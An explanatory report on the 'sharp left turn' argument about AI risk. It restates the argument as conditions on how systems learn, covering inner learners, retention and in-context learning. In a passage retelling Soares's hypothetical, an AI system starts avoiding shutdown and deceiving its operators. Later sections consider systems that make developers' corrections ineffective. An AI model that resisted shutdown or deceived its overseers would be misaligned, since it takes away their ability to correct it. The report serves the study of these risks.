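# The sharp left turn restated as conditions on how AI systems are trained

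## The original claim and its restatement in terms of training

The sharp left turn is a predicted event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system's abilities generalize suddenly and widely, far beyond its training, but its alignment does not. An aligned system pursues what its developers intend, including in situations its training did not cover. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, made the prediction under this name in 2022 and argued for it largely by analogy with human evolution. Critics replied that evolution is a poor guide to what happens when engineers train an AI. Several writers have since restated the claim so that it depends less on the analogy, by asking what would have to be true about how developers train and run a system for such a turn to occur.

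### Training and deployment

Today's general-purpose AI systems run on neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, its weight, and the weights together determine how the network responds to an input. A new network starts with random weights and produces noise. Gradient descent, the standard training method, turns it into something useful. The procedure runs the network on examples, measures the error, works out for every weight which direction of change would shrink that error, and moves each weight slightly that way. For a weight *w*, an error *L* and a small step size *η*, the update is *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*. Training repeats this step an enormous number of times. (Much of the literature says SGD, for stochastic gradient descent, the version that uses a small random batch of examples at each step.)

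Training begins with pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers feed a model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not adapted to any particular task.

Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces outputs, a scoring process rewards some and penalises others, and training adjusts the weights to make the rewarded kinds of output more likely. The scores may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer. Developers use this stage both to make models more capable and to make them behave as intended.

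Deployment means putting the system to use, inside the company or outside it. The weights usually stay fixed while people use the model. It can still get better at a task by using what is in its current input, such as a few worked examples, which researchers call in-context learning. Whatever a model learns this way is lost when the conversation ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to the kind of amnesia in which a patient forms no new lasting memories. Developers can update a model after release by training it further or connecting it to databases of recent facts. They also build scaffolding around models, which is software that gives the models tools, a memory and the means to work through long tasks.

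In this debate, an outer optimizer is the process that shapes a learner from outside, as gradient descent shapes a neural network and natural selection shapes a brain. An inner learner is a learning process that runs inside the system the outer optimizer has shaped, such as the learning a brain does during a lifetime. Developers decide what gradient descent rewards but have no such direct control over an inner learner, so it matters a lot how much of a system's ability comes from each.

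### Soares's prediction

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares guessed that one team's AI would eventually generalize well enough, and far enough outside its training, to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that it could then threaten the whole world on its own. Nobody would need to train it for its most skilled feats, and the same leap in capability would reveal that its alignment was shallow.

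Soares illustrates this with a fictional team, OpenMind. The team trains its systems in many video games and simulated environments, and has good luck getting them to pursue an objective that the operators describe in English. It trains them to let certain characters in the games remove them from play, hoping to make them accept shutdown. It trains them not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, hoping to limit their side effects. It also gives them moral dilemmas, and they learn the correct answers as readily as they do for anything else. The team decides that alignment was easy.

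Then one of the systems takes the sharp left turn. OpenMind had trained it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and this lesson in accurate thinking still works. But its training to accept shutdown stops working, and it starts to avoid shutdown and to deceive the operators when that is useful. Soares's explanation is that many kinds of training push a system towards the same accurate and effective ways of thinking, while nothing of similar strength pushes it towards its developers' goals.

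The evidence is mostly a single case, human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on their genes, both directly and through relatives. It worked through hunger, sexual desire and other drives, since apes could not reason about fitness. Their descendants eventually could, but they did not adopt fitness as their goal. They invented condoms and went on enjoying good food. Meanwhile, their abilities extended far beyond anything that selection had worked on. People reached the Moon, for example, without many generations of selection for rocket engineering. Soares adds that the change was abrupt by the standards of the animal kingdom, on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity.

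The sharp left turn requires only something like "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous". Soares says in a footnote that he is not predicting recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design, uses the gain to improve the design further, and so on. Self-improvement is one way the turn could happen, but humans have surpassed the other animals without understanding or controlling their own minds well enough to improve themselves this way.

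A follow-up essay of the same year comes closer to a statement about training. In it Soares answers an imagined opponent based on the researcher Vivek Hebbar, though he admits the portrayal may be inaccurate. The opponent holds that every gradient step teaches a system a little about how to achieve things and a little about what to achieve, so with a good enough measure of success developers could train until the system had learned both. Soares replies that this assumes all of the system's gains come from the training. Many might come from elsewhere, much as many of modern humans' abilities come from their culture and textbooks rather than their genomes. Developers who noticed bad behaviour after the turn might then be unable to train it away, at least easily and quickly, because gradient descent had not produced the new abilities.

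This reply led to the later restatements, and the original essay shows why the debate needed them. Soares concedes there that good answers to moral questions would not count much against the view, and that sceptics would probably stay sceptical until too late, since most of the early evidence Soares expected had already come in. A technical understanding of intelligence was one of the few things that might change Soares's mind. This leaves outsiders little to test as long as the argument relies on analogies with apes and rockets. They can test more once the claim is about where a system's learning takes place, because engineers can inspect this for a given system and often measure it.

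### The breakdown into claims and mechanisms

Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, found that colleagues there interpreted Soares's claim in different ways. Krakovna recalled in the interview *Victoria Krakovna on AGI Ruin, the Sharp Left Turn* that the claim sounded concerning but was vague, and that it referred to human evolution without showing how a turn would happen in a machine-learning system. The claim mattered to the team because, if the turn was likely enough, more of their research ought to go into preparing for it.

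In August 2022 Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, divided the prediction into three claims, the first of which has two optional additions:

- Claim 1: capabilities generalize far. The system performs well in new domains that its training did not optimize for, with no tuning for those domains.
- Claim 1a (optional): capabilities in different domains all generalize at the same time.
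- Claim 1b (optional): they do so in a discrete jump, or phase transition, rather than continuously.
- Claim 2: alignment techniques that worked before fail during the transition.
- Claim 3: humans cannot intervene to prevent the transition or to align the system through it.

Claim 1 is included because nobody is going to train an AI directly to disempower humanity, so a system that was good at this would have to use abilities it had learned for other purposes. Claim 2 could come true if the new system got its abilities from a new source, or if more of the same training made it qualitatively more capable. Under claim 3, people might miss the change because it was too fast or they were not paying attention, or they might see it and still fail to make progress on alignment in time.

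The later debate centers on a sentence about claim 1. Krakovna and colleagues propose that capabilities will generalize far if learning, reasoning or other cognitive work takes place outside the optimization process, as human culture develops outside genetic evolution and moves faster. This keeps only the part of the evolutionary story that could apply to a machine. It also turns a forecast into a conditional statement, so a critic can accept the conditional but dispute whether any AI system will meet its condition.

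Several mechanisms have been proposed for a sharp left turn. The AI could find a better way to learn than gradient descent, for example by writing documents to itself or searching for the prompts that bring out its best performance. Gradient descent could also happen to produce a general method for learning new things, known as a meta-learning algorithm, which would replace the network's separate rules of thumb for each domain and greatly speed up its learning. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has suggested further possibilities: the system might search through options internally, host a process of natural selection among its internal parts, reason about how to think better, or send out subordinate agents.

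Other mechanisms lengthen the chain of thought that a system can sustain. Developers might give it a memory that accumulates knowledge over time. Even if they try not to, it might gain one anyway, because its outputs change the world and those changes affect its later inputs. Or some input, such as an explanation of how to reason step by step in a certain field, might trigger a faster mode of thinking, so that the same computation supports the equivalent of a week's thought instead of a day's.

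Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a bottleneck could explain the jump in the optional claim 1b. A system might improve steadily at many skills but lack one thing it needs to use them well. This could be, for example, an understanding of its own situation, including how its training and deployment work. Once the system gained that understanding, its existing skills would become much more effective at once.

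Some of the mechanisms on the 2022 list have since become ordinary engineering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI agents that have memory as one of their tools, and "reasoning systems" that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers deliberately trained models to write out these steps, so this better mode of thinking came in large part from gradient descent and did not depend on a chance input. Finding one of the listed mechanisms in a system is therefore weak evidence for a sharp left turn. How much the system learns through the mechanism, and whether that learning lasts, matter more.

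Krakovna still endorsed the breakdown later, but saw the sharp left turn as a special case of a broader account of AI risk. That account needs claims 1 and 3 but neither of the optional additions. It probably also needs a weaker form of claim 2, in which alignment techniques fail in some way as systems grow more powerful without being fundamentally inadequate. On this view, there can be danger even if nothing sudden happens. Comments on the post also corrected claim 1, pointing out that humans show that a mind whose abilities generalize far is possible, but the threat requires that developers are likely to find and build one.

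### Five conditions

Later restatements set different conditions. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the researcher Quintin Pope (2023) argues against the analogy on the grounds that the human leap came from an arrangement no sensible developer would copy. In his account, brains learned vastly faster than genes could change, culture began to pass on some of that learning, and evolution did not correct the process. His objection also implies a condition for the leap, since a developer who did copy this arrangement should expect one. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, thinks this leaves something out, and asks whether a system can generate ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them.

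The argument also concerns a system's changes to itself. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, worked through a hypothetical training process with Soares to find where they disagreed. One worry in the resulting *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* is that an AI reflecting on what it "really wants" may arrive at something its developers did not want. Karnofsky thought the alignment difficulty was less important than Soares did, and he counted the likelihood of a sharp left turn as a separate disagreement.

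*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* makes a related argument about continual learning, which is learning during deployment that persists from one task or session to the next, in weights or in stored text. At present, developers' safety measures are the last step in shaping a model before it goes into use. With continual learning, more learning would follow those measures, and an agent's goals could shift as it reasoned about its objectives or as ideas spread between copies of a model through a shared memory.

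Sorting these arguments by what they require of the learning process gives five conditions. The list is this report's synthesis, and no author uses all of it.

| Condition | What it requires | Whose restatement needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The inner learner gains ability much faster than the outer optimizer can add it | Krakovna and colleagues; Pope |
| Retention | Part of what the inner learner learns survives, and later learning builds on it | Pope; Byrnes, as accumulation; Krakovna and colleagues, for notes and added memory |
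| Selection | The system can tell its better ideas from its worse ones, by an outside check or its own judgment | Byrnes |
| Self-revision | The system changes its own goals, methods, code or successor | Soares, in Karnofsky's account |
| Weak supervision | Learning runs for long stretches without correction by developers or the outer optimizer | Pope |

The table does not match these accounts exactly. Krakovna and colleagues initially require only learning outside the outer optimizer, and introduce speed through their comparison with culture. Byrnes's generation of ideas has no row of its own, because a system that produced no new ideas would have nothing to select or retain. Pope also specifies an inner learner whose objective leaves out human values, which concerns the goals the system ends up with rather than how fast its abilities grow. In a footnote, Soares describes self-revision as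 optional for the growth in abilities, while the discussion with Karnofsky treats one form of it as a way to lose alignment.

Each condition is a matter of degree. Speed is a ratio between two rates of learning. A model that loses everything at the end of a conversation retains less than one that can reread its own notes. A chess program with an exact test for checkmate can select more reliably than a system that has to judge a business plan. Supervision can range from a review of every step to a glance once a month. In replies to readers of the review, Byrnes defined the turn as the change from no open-ended autonomous learning to some, and said that it need not happen overnight. Byrnes guessed that the transition would be more gradual than a single training run and take perhaps a couple of years.

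A condition that grows gradually can still have an abrupt effect. In one of the mechanisms Krakovna and colleagues describe, a system with a memory adds to its knowledge bit by bit until it reaches a critical point, and the alignment methods appear to work until then.

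## How much faster the inner learner must be

Pope accepts that brains learn much faster than genes change. He argues that this gap was so large, and evolution wasted so much of what brains learned, that these two facts explain the whole human leap. We should expect an AI to repeat the leap for the same reasons only if it has a similar gap and similar waste.

### The human case in numbers

Pope begins with an animal species that has no culture. The members of a generation learn all their lives, and together they take many billions of learning steps. Then they die, and everything they learned disappears. Some left more offspring than others, which slightly shifts the mix of genes, and the next generation starts learning from nothing.

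Humans go through the same cycle, except that before they die they teach some of what they know to the young, who therefore learn from better material than their parents had. Engineers do something similar, called distillation, when they train a new network on the outputs of an older one.

Pope makes a rough estimate of the difference by assuming that a brain makes two learning updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. Twenty years is about 630 million seconds, so one brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. Pope also assumes that only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns becomes a lasting part of culture. That leaves about 120,000 updates, which Pope rounds to 100,000. On these assumptions, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

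The calculation treats one update in a brain as equal to one generation of natural selection. Pope considers this generous to evolution, because a brain's update probably gathers more information. The calculation also counts only one brain, though a population has many, and much of what they learn is the same.

On this account, our ancestors' brains became more capable smoothly as they grew larger and more efficient, with no sudden change required. This had little effect as long as what each individual learned was lost at death. Once culture could pass that learning on, it began to accumulate, although the capacity to learn had existed all along. AI researchers call this an overhang, meaning that an ability or resource already exists but some obstacle keeps it from having its full effect.

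But the figure of 100,000 cannot describe most of human history. If each generation had added as much as 120,000 generations of selection, then 20 years of culture would have matched 2.4 million years of evolution. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, or 15,000 generations of 20 years, and lived by hunting and gathering for nearly all of them. Either early cultures kept far less than one part in 10,000, or most of what they kept did little to improve their abilities. Pope's estimate concerns information, so it is compatible with both possibilities. In either case, being able to pass information between generations was not enough by itself to produce rapid progress.

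### Three conditions for a repeat

From the human case Pope derives three things that an AI developer would have to do to get a sharp left turn by the same mechanism:

1. Deliberately create an inner learner, and a very obvious one, whose own training objective makes no mention of human values.
2. Give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer optimizer has.
3. Let it run freely, without supervision, limits or interventions from the outer optimizer.

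The human brain's objective is to predict sensory input and obtain rewards such as food, and it does not include genetic fitness. Evolution also does not correct a person's learning when it becomes bad for reproduction.

Pope thinks even a developer who cared only about capability would not want this arrangement, because it uses resources so poorly. He compares evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who fit landmines in place of hubcaps. Their cars sometimes explode, but other manufacturers can learn almost nothing from this about their own cars.

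Pope suggests that developers who worry they have accidentally built an evolution-style inner learner look for a part of the system that updates its parameters (mainly weights) about a billion times as often as the outer optimizer does. This test would catch a component whose parameters changed constantly while the system ran, but it would miss a system that learned by writing text, because an agent that keeps notes may never change a parameter between releases, however much it learns.

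Pope's evidence that AI training lacks the disparity comes mostly from how developers use their computing power. To imitate evolution, a developer would run millions of small training runs with slightly different network designs, keep the best designs and throw the trained networks away. Pope writes that the best way known to turn a fixed amount of computing power into capability is instead to train one big model following scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to experiments, for how performance improves with more parameters and data. He cites the laws from the paper on DeepMind's Chinchilla model.

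OpenAI tuned its methods on small models before it trained GPT-4, and it could predict some of GPT-4's performance from models that had used 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. Pope doubts that all this tuning took as much compute as the final run. If he is right, there was no large amount of discarded learning to recover.

Researchers have also built training methods with an explicit inner and outer loop. One of them, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), looks for starting weights from which a network can adapt quickly to a new task. The inner loop adapts the network to a task, and the outer loop adjusts the starting weights according to how well the adapted network performs. By Pope's account, MAML used 10 to 40 times more compute in the inner loop than in the outer loop, rather than billions of times more. A later paper, *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, got about the same performance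 after removing almost all of that inner computation, and even after removing the inner loop entirely.

Developers do discard something that resembles a lifetime of learning, since they train each new model from scratch. Pope replies that each leading model uses several times more compute than the one before, so the discarded compute is small compared with what the new model uses. If every model uses *k* times the compute of its predecessor, all earlier models together used at most 1/(*k* − 1) of what the newest one uses. For *k* = 10 this limit is 11 percent, and for *k* = 3 it is half. Recovering all of the discarded compute would therefore fall far short of a 100,000-fold gain.

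This evidence dates from 2023 or earlier. Developers have since trained models to produce long chains of thought, the written reasoning that comes before an answer, and a reader of Pope's post asked whether this training now roughly meets his conditions. Another reader saw two differences from evolution. Gradient descent can adjust the weights in response to the contents of the chain of thought, whereas natural selection cannot write an animal's experiences into its genes. The model also begins each chain with a representation of human values that it learned earlier, while a newborn brain has to start over. The same reader expected developers to eventually give up readable chains of thought because human language is not the best medium for every problem, which would remove part of the first difference.

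### An illustrative formula

The dispute involves several quantities that are easy to confuse, and a simple formula keeps them apart. It is an illustration and does not come from the literature:

gain per outer step = *g*_out + *r* × *N* × *g*_in

One step of the outer optimizer adds ability *g*_out, and one step of the inner learner adds ability *g*_in. The inner learner takes *N* steps for each outer step, and a fraction *r* of its gains remains available for later learning. The speed condition concerns how *N* × *g*_in compares with *g*_out, and the retention condition concerns *r*. Because *r* and *N* are multiplied together, even a very fast inner learner contributes nothing lasting if *r* is zero.

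If one inner step is worth one outer step, *g*_out and *g*_in both equal 1. With Pope's numbers for humans, *N* = 1.2 billion and *r* = 1/10,000, the gain per generation is then 1 + 120,000, or 120,001. Without culture, *r* is zero and the gain is 1. Culture would contribute as much as genetic evolution once *r* reached one part in 1.2 billion.

A language model in reinforcement learning might work on a mathematics problem for 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and receive a score, after which the training software discards the context. *N* is 100,000 but *r* is zero, so the gain is just *g*_out, and a longer episode would not change that. The model may have discovered a good method halfway through the problem, but it carries into the next episode only what the gradient step put into its weights, which already counts as part of *g*_out.

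A deployed agent that keeps notes is a different case because the outer optimizer takes no steps between releases. A gain "per outer step" can't be calculated until the next release, so it makes more sense to add up the gains over time. If the agent processes a million tokens a day for 180 days and retains one part in 10,000 of what it learns, it keeps the equivalent of 18,000 inner steps.

The ratio of inner to outer learning over that half-year is infinite because there was no outer learning, which is not alarming in itself. The ratio would also be infinite for an agent that had learned only where its user files invoices. For this kind of agent, it is more useful to compare the inner learning with what a new release would add. If six months of notes improve the agent by a hundredth as much as the next release does, the outer optimizer still accounts for nearly all the improvement.

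On the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope said it was very good that GPT-4 updated its parameters only when developers explicitly ran training on inputs and outputs they could see. A human brain can adopt a completely different moral philosophy through reflection, with no outward sign, and Pope considered this a bad property for an AI. An agent that keeps notes falls between GPT-4 and the brain. Its behaviour can change without a training run, but developers can read the notes if they are in plain language and someone takes the time.

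The formula has serious limits because a token is not equivalent to a learning update. A model learns nothing from many of the tokens it processes, while a single gradient step can adjust every weight in the network. Setting *g*_in equal to *g*_out is therefore much harder to defend here than in Pope's estimate for brains.

One outer step also pools many episodes. If a developer runs 10,000 episodes of 100,000 tokens for each gradient step, *N* is a billion, close to Pope's figure for a human generation. But those episodes run in parallel and cannot build on one another, so they are very different from one learner taking a billion steps in sequence.

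The ratio *g*_in/*g*_out therefore has to be measured. One reader told Pope that learning in context is much faster than learning by gradient descent. Pope guessed that the two were within a factor of ten of each other and useful for different things. A developer could check this for a particular model by putting new material into the context of one copy, training another copy on the same material, and testing both. The ratio would probably vary by task.

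*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* proposes a related quantity called optimization slack, meaning how much an inner learner can do before the outer process corrects it. It could be measured by the number of unsupervised internal computations between one rewarded action and the next, or by the causal distance between a training signal and the parts of the system it changes. The essay also suggests training one agent with frequent feedback and another with sparse feedback, then comparing how well each agent's alignment carries over to a new situation. This would test something the formula leaves out, because *r* and *N* describe only how much a system learns, not the goals it ends up with.

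### Animals also pass on what they learn

The break-even figure of one part in 1.2 billion creates a problem for Pope's account, because many animals pass on at least that much. If a species retained even one part in a million, it would, by the formula, learn about 1,200 times as fast as its genes change, yet only humans have built a civilization.

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit made this objection without the arithmetic. Animals pass information between generations through many channels besides genes, including teaching, imitation, chemical signals and changes to the environment such as beaver dams. Monkeys have mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another animal perform it. These make up about 10 percent of the neurons in two brain regions, which Kulveit takes as a sign of a high-capacity channel for imitation. Passing on what one has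 learned is so useful that ways of doing it have evolved repeatedly. It would therefore be surprising if humans were the first to gain an enormous benefit from it.

Pope replied that the channels through which animals pass on what they learn are saturated, meaning they carry about as much as they ever will. Each generation therefore gets the same fixed advantage over what its genes alone would provide. A young lion that learns to hunt by watching its mother ends up about as good at hunting as she was. Human culture can pass on more and more, so each generation starts with more than the last one did.

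With this reply the account holds, but *r* must now mean the share of a parent's knowledge that adds to a growing stock, rather than the share that reaches the young, which may be large in lions. For an AI agent, the equivalent question is whether its notes file makes it better every month or fills up in the first week with facts about one office and then changes little.

Kulveit prefers a different explanation of the human case, in which the decisive event was the start of cultural evolution. Ideas and practices began to replicate from brain to brain. This started a second evolutionary search, which ran in many brains at once, much faster than the genetic one, and found fire, symbolic language and trade. The capacity to pass information from parent to child may have grown as a result of cultural evolution, rather than causing it, because there was now more worth learning.

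Kulveit illustrates the difference with a fantasy world in which repeating an exact 128-bit string lets a human ancestor cast a powerful spell. For a million years, the ancestors might have had ample capacity to pass on 128 bits and lacked only the string. Progress would be abrupt, and nobody could have predicted it by measuring how much information the ancestors could pass on. He concludes that people do not understand the human transition well enough to rule out the same cause in AI development. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* takes up the same point and lists symbolic language, high-fidelity imitation and new social structures as candidates for the key innovation.

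The objection gives more reason to doubt Pope's confidence than his figures. Pope argues that we understand the mechanism, that it is absent from AI, and that evolution is therefore irrelevant. Kulveit denies that we understand the mechanism. This does not by itself make a sharp left turn in AI more likely, and Kulveit, like Pope, is sceptical of strong conclusions drawn from human evolution, including those about sudden jumps.

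### When better retention produces a jump

In the formula, the gain rises in proportion to *r*. If an agent's notes become slightly more useful each month, its rate of learning also rises slightly each month, so a sudden jump would need some additional cause.

Retention might arrive all at once in a system whose inner learner is already fast, as when a developer switches on a permanent memory. The size of the possible jump then depends on how much learning was being lost. If *N* is 100 and the two kinds of step are worth the same, even perfect retention multiplies the rate of progress by only 101. If *N* is 1.2 billion, retaining one part in a million multiplies it by about 1,200. Pope claims that modern AI training has no large overhang, which in effect means that it is closer to the case where *N* is 100.

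Copying can also produce a threshold. Suppose 1,000 people hold an idea, and each round of copying replaces every holder with an average of *R* new ones. After 50 rounds, about five people hold the idea if *R* is 0.9, and more than 117,000 do if *R* is 1.1. Kulveit points to the same effect in epidemics, where a small change in how easily a virus spreads decides whether it dies out. Just above the threshold, growth can still be slow at first. With *R* at 1.01, the 1,000 holders become only about 1,645 after 50 rounds, which would give an observer time to notice the change.

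In 2022, Krakovna and colleagues described a bottleneck they call a capability overhang, which depends on a missing skill rather than on copying. Suppose a task requires ten skills and the system succeeds only if all ten work. If nine of them work 95 percent of the time and the last works 5 percent of the time, the system succeeds on about 3 percent of attempts. If the last skill also improves to 95 percent, the system succeeds on about 60 percent.

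Whether this looks like a jump depends on how the last skill develops. If it improves gradually from 5 to 95 percent over two years, success on the task rises gradually too. Krakovna and colleagues had in mind cases where the skill appears all at once, as when a few worked examples in the input bring out an ability the model had already learned in training. No gradient update happens at that moment, so an alignment method that acts through gradient updates cannot respond. A bottleneck shared by many tasks would also explain why abilities in different domains might improve at the same time.

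One reader of Pope's post thought that understanding itself might be such a bottleneck. On this view, a learner crosses a threshold when it understands enough to choose what to study, judge which sources are good, and build one insight on another without errors piling up. The reader imagined giving copies of his 12-year-old self 1,000 years to read the whole internet. He doubted they would produce much of use, but thought copies of his 19-year-old self had some chance of producing something extremely useful. The effect could be larger for an AI than it was for early humans, because the accumulated culture already exists and the AI has read much of it.

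Crossing this threshold would raise *g*_in, which the formula wrongly treats as constant. It would also raise *r*, because sound insights are worth keeping. Both changes would apply to everything the system had read, so the threshold could matter even where Pope is right about compute.

Another reader replied that moderately intelligent people can already use scientific reasoning well when bias does not interfere, so grasping it probably does not separate ordinary minds from superhuman ones. The same reader accepted that an AI might improve abruptly if it could suddenly tell good training data from bad. But if developers use each model to filter or write the training data for the next, the benefit arrives gradually. This is a good reason to expect capabilities to rise more smoothly from better use of text, provided developers pass on each improvement as it comes. It applies less well to an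 agent that learns to choose its own reading after release.

### Whether billions are necessary

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in his *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that Pope's three conditions are stricter than necessary for a dangerous turn. He says it makes no difference whether a developer creates the inner learner deliberately or by accident. He also sees no reason to require a factor of billions, since it should be enough for the inner learner to be better at the kinds of optimization that matter.

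The formula supports Mowshowitz on this point. The inner learner overtakes the outer optimizer once *r* × *N* × *g*_in exceeds *g*_out. If the steps are of equal value and one part in 10,000 survives, this happens when *N* passes 10,000. Evolution's *N* was a billion, but overtaking doesn't require a number that large. A larger *N* does allow a larger jump, and developers would have much more time to react if *r* × *N* × *g*_in were 20 times *g*_out than if it were 100,000 times *g*_out.

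Pope answered that his list covered only what it would take for AI to repeat the human sharp left turn for the same mechanistic reasons, not every way an AI could become misaligned. He also thinks progress could be fast by other routes, such as AIs doing AI research or gathering their own training data, but he expects neither to release an optimizer many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. Mowshowitz thinks both routes closely resemble human culture and does not see why they should produce a smaller speed-up than it did.

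Mowshowitz's *Response* points out that a sharp left turn can happen while the outer optimizer is still acting, if it is too weak to keep control. Natural selection has always acted on human culture. For example, religious communities that forbade their members to have children stayed small for that reason. But selection restrained culture better when culture changed slowly, and it now lags far behind.

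A reader of Pope's post argued that the outer optimizer could lose control of an AI either because its corrections come too late or because the system learns to behave during training in ways that make them ineffective. Pope replied that developers, unlike evolution, can choose how many supervised steps to take for each step the system runs, and can intervene whenever they want. This is a good answer to the worry about late corrections, at least for developers willing to pay for the supervision, but it doesn't address a system that makes the corrections ineffective.

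Byrnes accepted Pope's conditions and suggested that the world might meet them even if no single developer did. Some developers care little about safety, and one group's training run could produce abilities that no earlier system had. Pope said he did not expect any developer to suddenly get 100,000 to a billion times more compute than everyone before. Byrnes thought this missed the point, because a better algorithm could make one run qualitatively different without such an increase. Pope agreed that this kind of jump was more likely, but said it had nothing to do with the mechanism behind the human jump.

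Another question is whether the human case is evidence at all. Mowshowitz asks readers to imagine that civilization had instead developed steadily over millions of years and that people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness. Everyone would have found that reassuring about AI, so the actual history must be at least weak evidence for concern.

Pope replied in terms of probabilities. Let *H* be the hypothesis that general features of optimization cause sharp left turns. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, gives

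odds of *H* after = odds of *H* before × P(human turn | *H*) / P(human turn | not *H*)

Both sides can agree that the top probability is close to 1. Soares's argument works only if the bottom one is close to 0. If it is 0.01, even odds become 100 to 1. Pope thinks the bottom probability is also close to 1, because evolution's wasteful arrangement would have led to the human turn whether or not *H* is true. In that case the ratio is about 1 and the odds barely change. Someone who puts the bottom probability at 0.5, because the human transition is still poorly understood, would move from even odds to 2 to 1.

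Kulveit's doubts about the human transition make a value near 1 hard to defend but do not bring it close to 0, so the human case seems to be weak evidence for a general tendency. Pope thought Mowshowitz's imagined history was close to impossible, while Mowshowitz found it easy to picture. But Mowshowitz granted that if evolution's path was bound to happen, people should stop citing it and discuss the mechanisms directly.

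## Learning from context with fixed weights

In-context learning, which leaves a model's weights unchanged, is the clearest example of an inner learner in current AI systems. Gradient descent, rather than an engineer, produced its method of learning, because that method improved performance on the training tasks.

### How training produces a learner

Suppose developers train a network on millions of small prediction problems, each with its own hidden rule. The network is given some solved examples and has to predict the answer to one more. Memorising answers doesn't help because the rule changes every time, so the error falls only if the network works out the rule from the examples. Gradient descent therefore favours weights that carry out some learning procedure, which is called meta-learning. Predicting text creates a similar pressure, since a document often has its own names, notation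 and conventions that can be learned only from its earlier pages.

The early experiments used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry forward internal numbers called the hidden state. Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell published one such experiment in 2001. In 2016 Wang and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Their network's input included its own previous action and reward, so it could change its behaviour within an episode while its weights stayed the same. Duan and colleagues summarised the principle in the title of a paper that year, "Fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning".

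Later work used transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Garg and colleagues in 2022, and then Akyürek and colleagues, trained transformers on randomly generated regression problems and found that the transformers could match models fitted to the same examples by gradient descent. Also in 2022, Laskin and colleagues introduced algorithm distillation, which trains a transformer to imitate the records of reinforcement-learning agents as they improve. They hoped the transformer would learn the process of improvement as well as the finished skill, but researchers still dispute whether it learned the process.

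### A step of gradient descent inside a forward pass

A forward pass is one run of an input through a network's layers. Suppose the input contains two solved examples, *x* = 1 with *y* = 2 and *x* = 2 with *y* = 4, and the network must predict *y* for *x* = 3. The hidden rule is *y* = 2*x*, so the right answer is 6.

An ordinary learner could fit the model *y* = *wx* by gradient descent. Let the error be half the sum of the squared differences between predictions and answers, and let *w* start at 0. The first step gives

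*w* = *η* × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 10*η*

With a step size *η* of 0.1, *w* becomes 1 and the prediction for *x* = 3 is 3, halfway to the right answer.

A transformer can get the same number from attention, the operation that lets one position in the input draw on the others. An attention layer compares a "query" at the current position with a "key" at each earlier position. It then adds up the "values" stored at those positions, counting the closer matches more heavily. Let the query be the new *x*, let each key be an example's *x*, and let each value be that example's *y*. If the layer also multiplies the total by 0.1, its output is

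0.1 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 0.1 × (6 + 24) = 3

The two results agree for any set of examples, because both calculations multiply and add the same numbers in a different order. The network never stores *w*, and its own weights don't change. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) describes this equivalence and proves that a single layer of this kind, trained on random linear regression problems, can do no better than one step of gradient descent.

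A second layer can take a second step only if the first layer also subtracts from each example's answer the part that the model already explains, which leaves 1 and 2 in place of 2 and 4. The second layer then adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6), or 1.5, and the prediction rises to 4.5. A third layer brings it to 5.25. Each layer in this example halves the remaining error, so the number of layers limits how close the network can get to the correct answer.

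Training does find such weights, at least in small networks. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) first built the weights by hand, then trained a single attention layer on random problems, each with ten examples and ten input variables. On 10,000 new problems, the trained layer's predictions almost matched those of one gradient step. After a simple rescaling, the researchers could average the trained weights with the hand-built ones without losing accuracy. The layer and the gradient step also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. Networks with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps because they had also learned to transform the inputs between steps, which sped up the fitting.

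Most of these networks left out softmax, a normalising operation in standard attention, and the match was looser when it was included. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their account to explain only part of what large models do in context, and other mechanisms may matter more there. But the experiments show that training a network by gradient descent only to predict well can produce another learning algorithm inside it.

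### What a meta-trained learner picks up first

The inner learner may also learn things in a different order from the process that made it. Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, compared two kinds of system on the same tasks. One was an ordinary network trained by gradient descent on a single problem. The other was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, already trained on many millions of problems from the same family. Rabinowitz froze the LSTM's weights and gave it a new problem, so all its further learning took place in its hidden state. He probed both systems at each stage to see which parts of the problem they had learned.

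The first task was linear regression with several inputs and outputs. Any such problem splits into independent components, whose strengths are the singular values of the matrix that links inputs to outputs. Earlier research had shown that ordinary networks learn the strong components first. The second task was to learn a curve made from five sine waves. Ordinary networks learn the slow waves before the fast ones.

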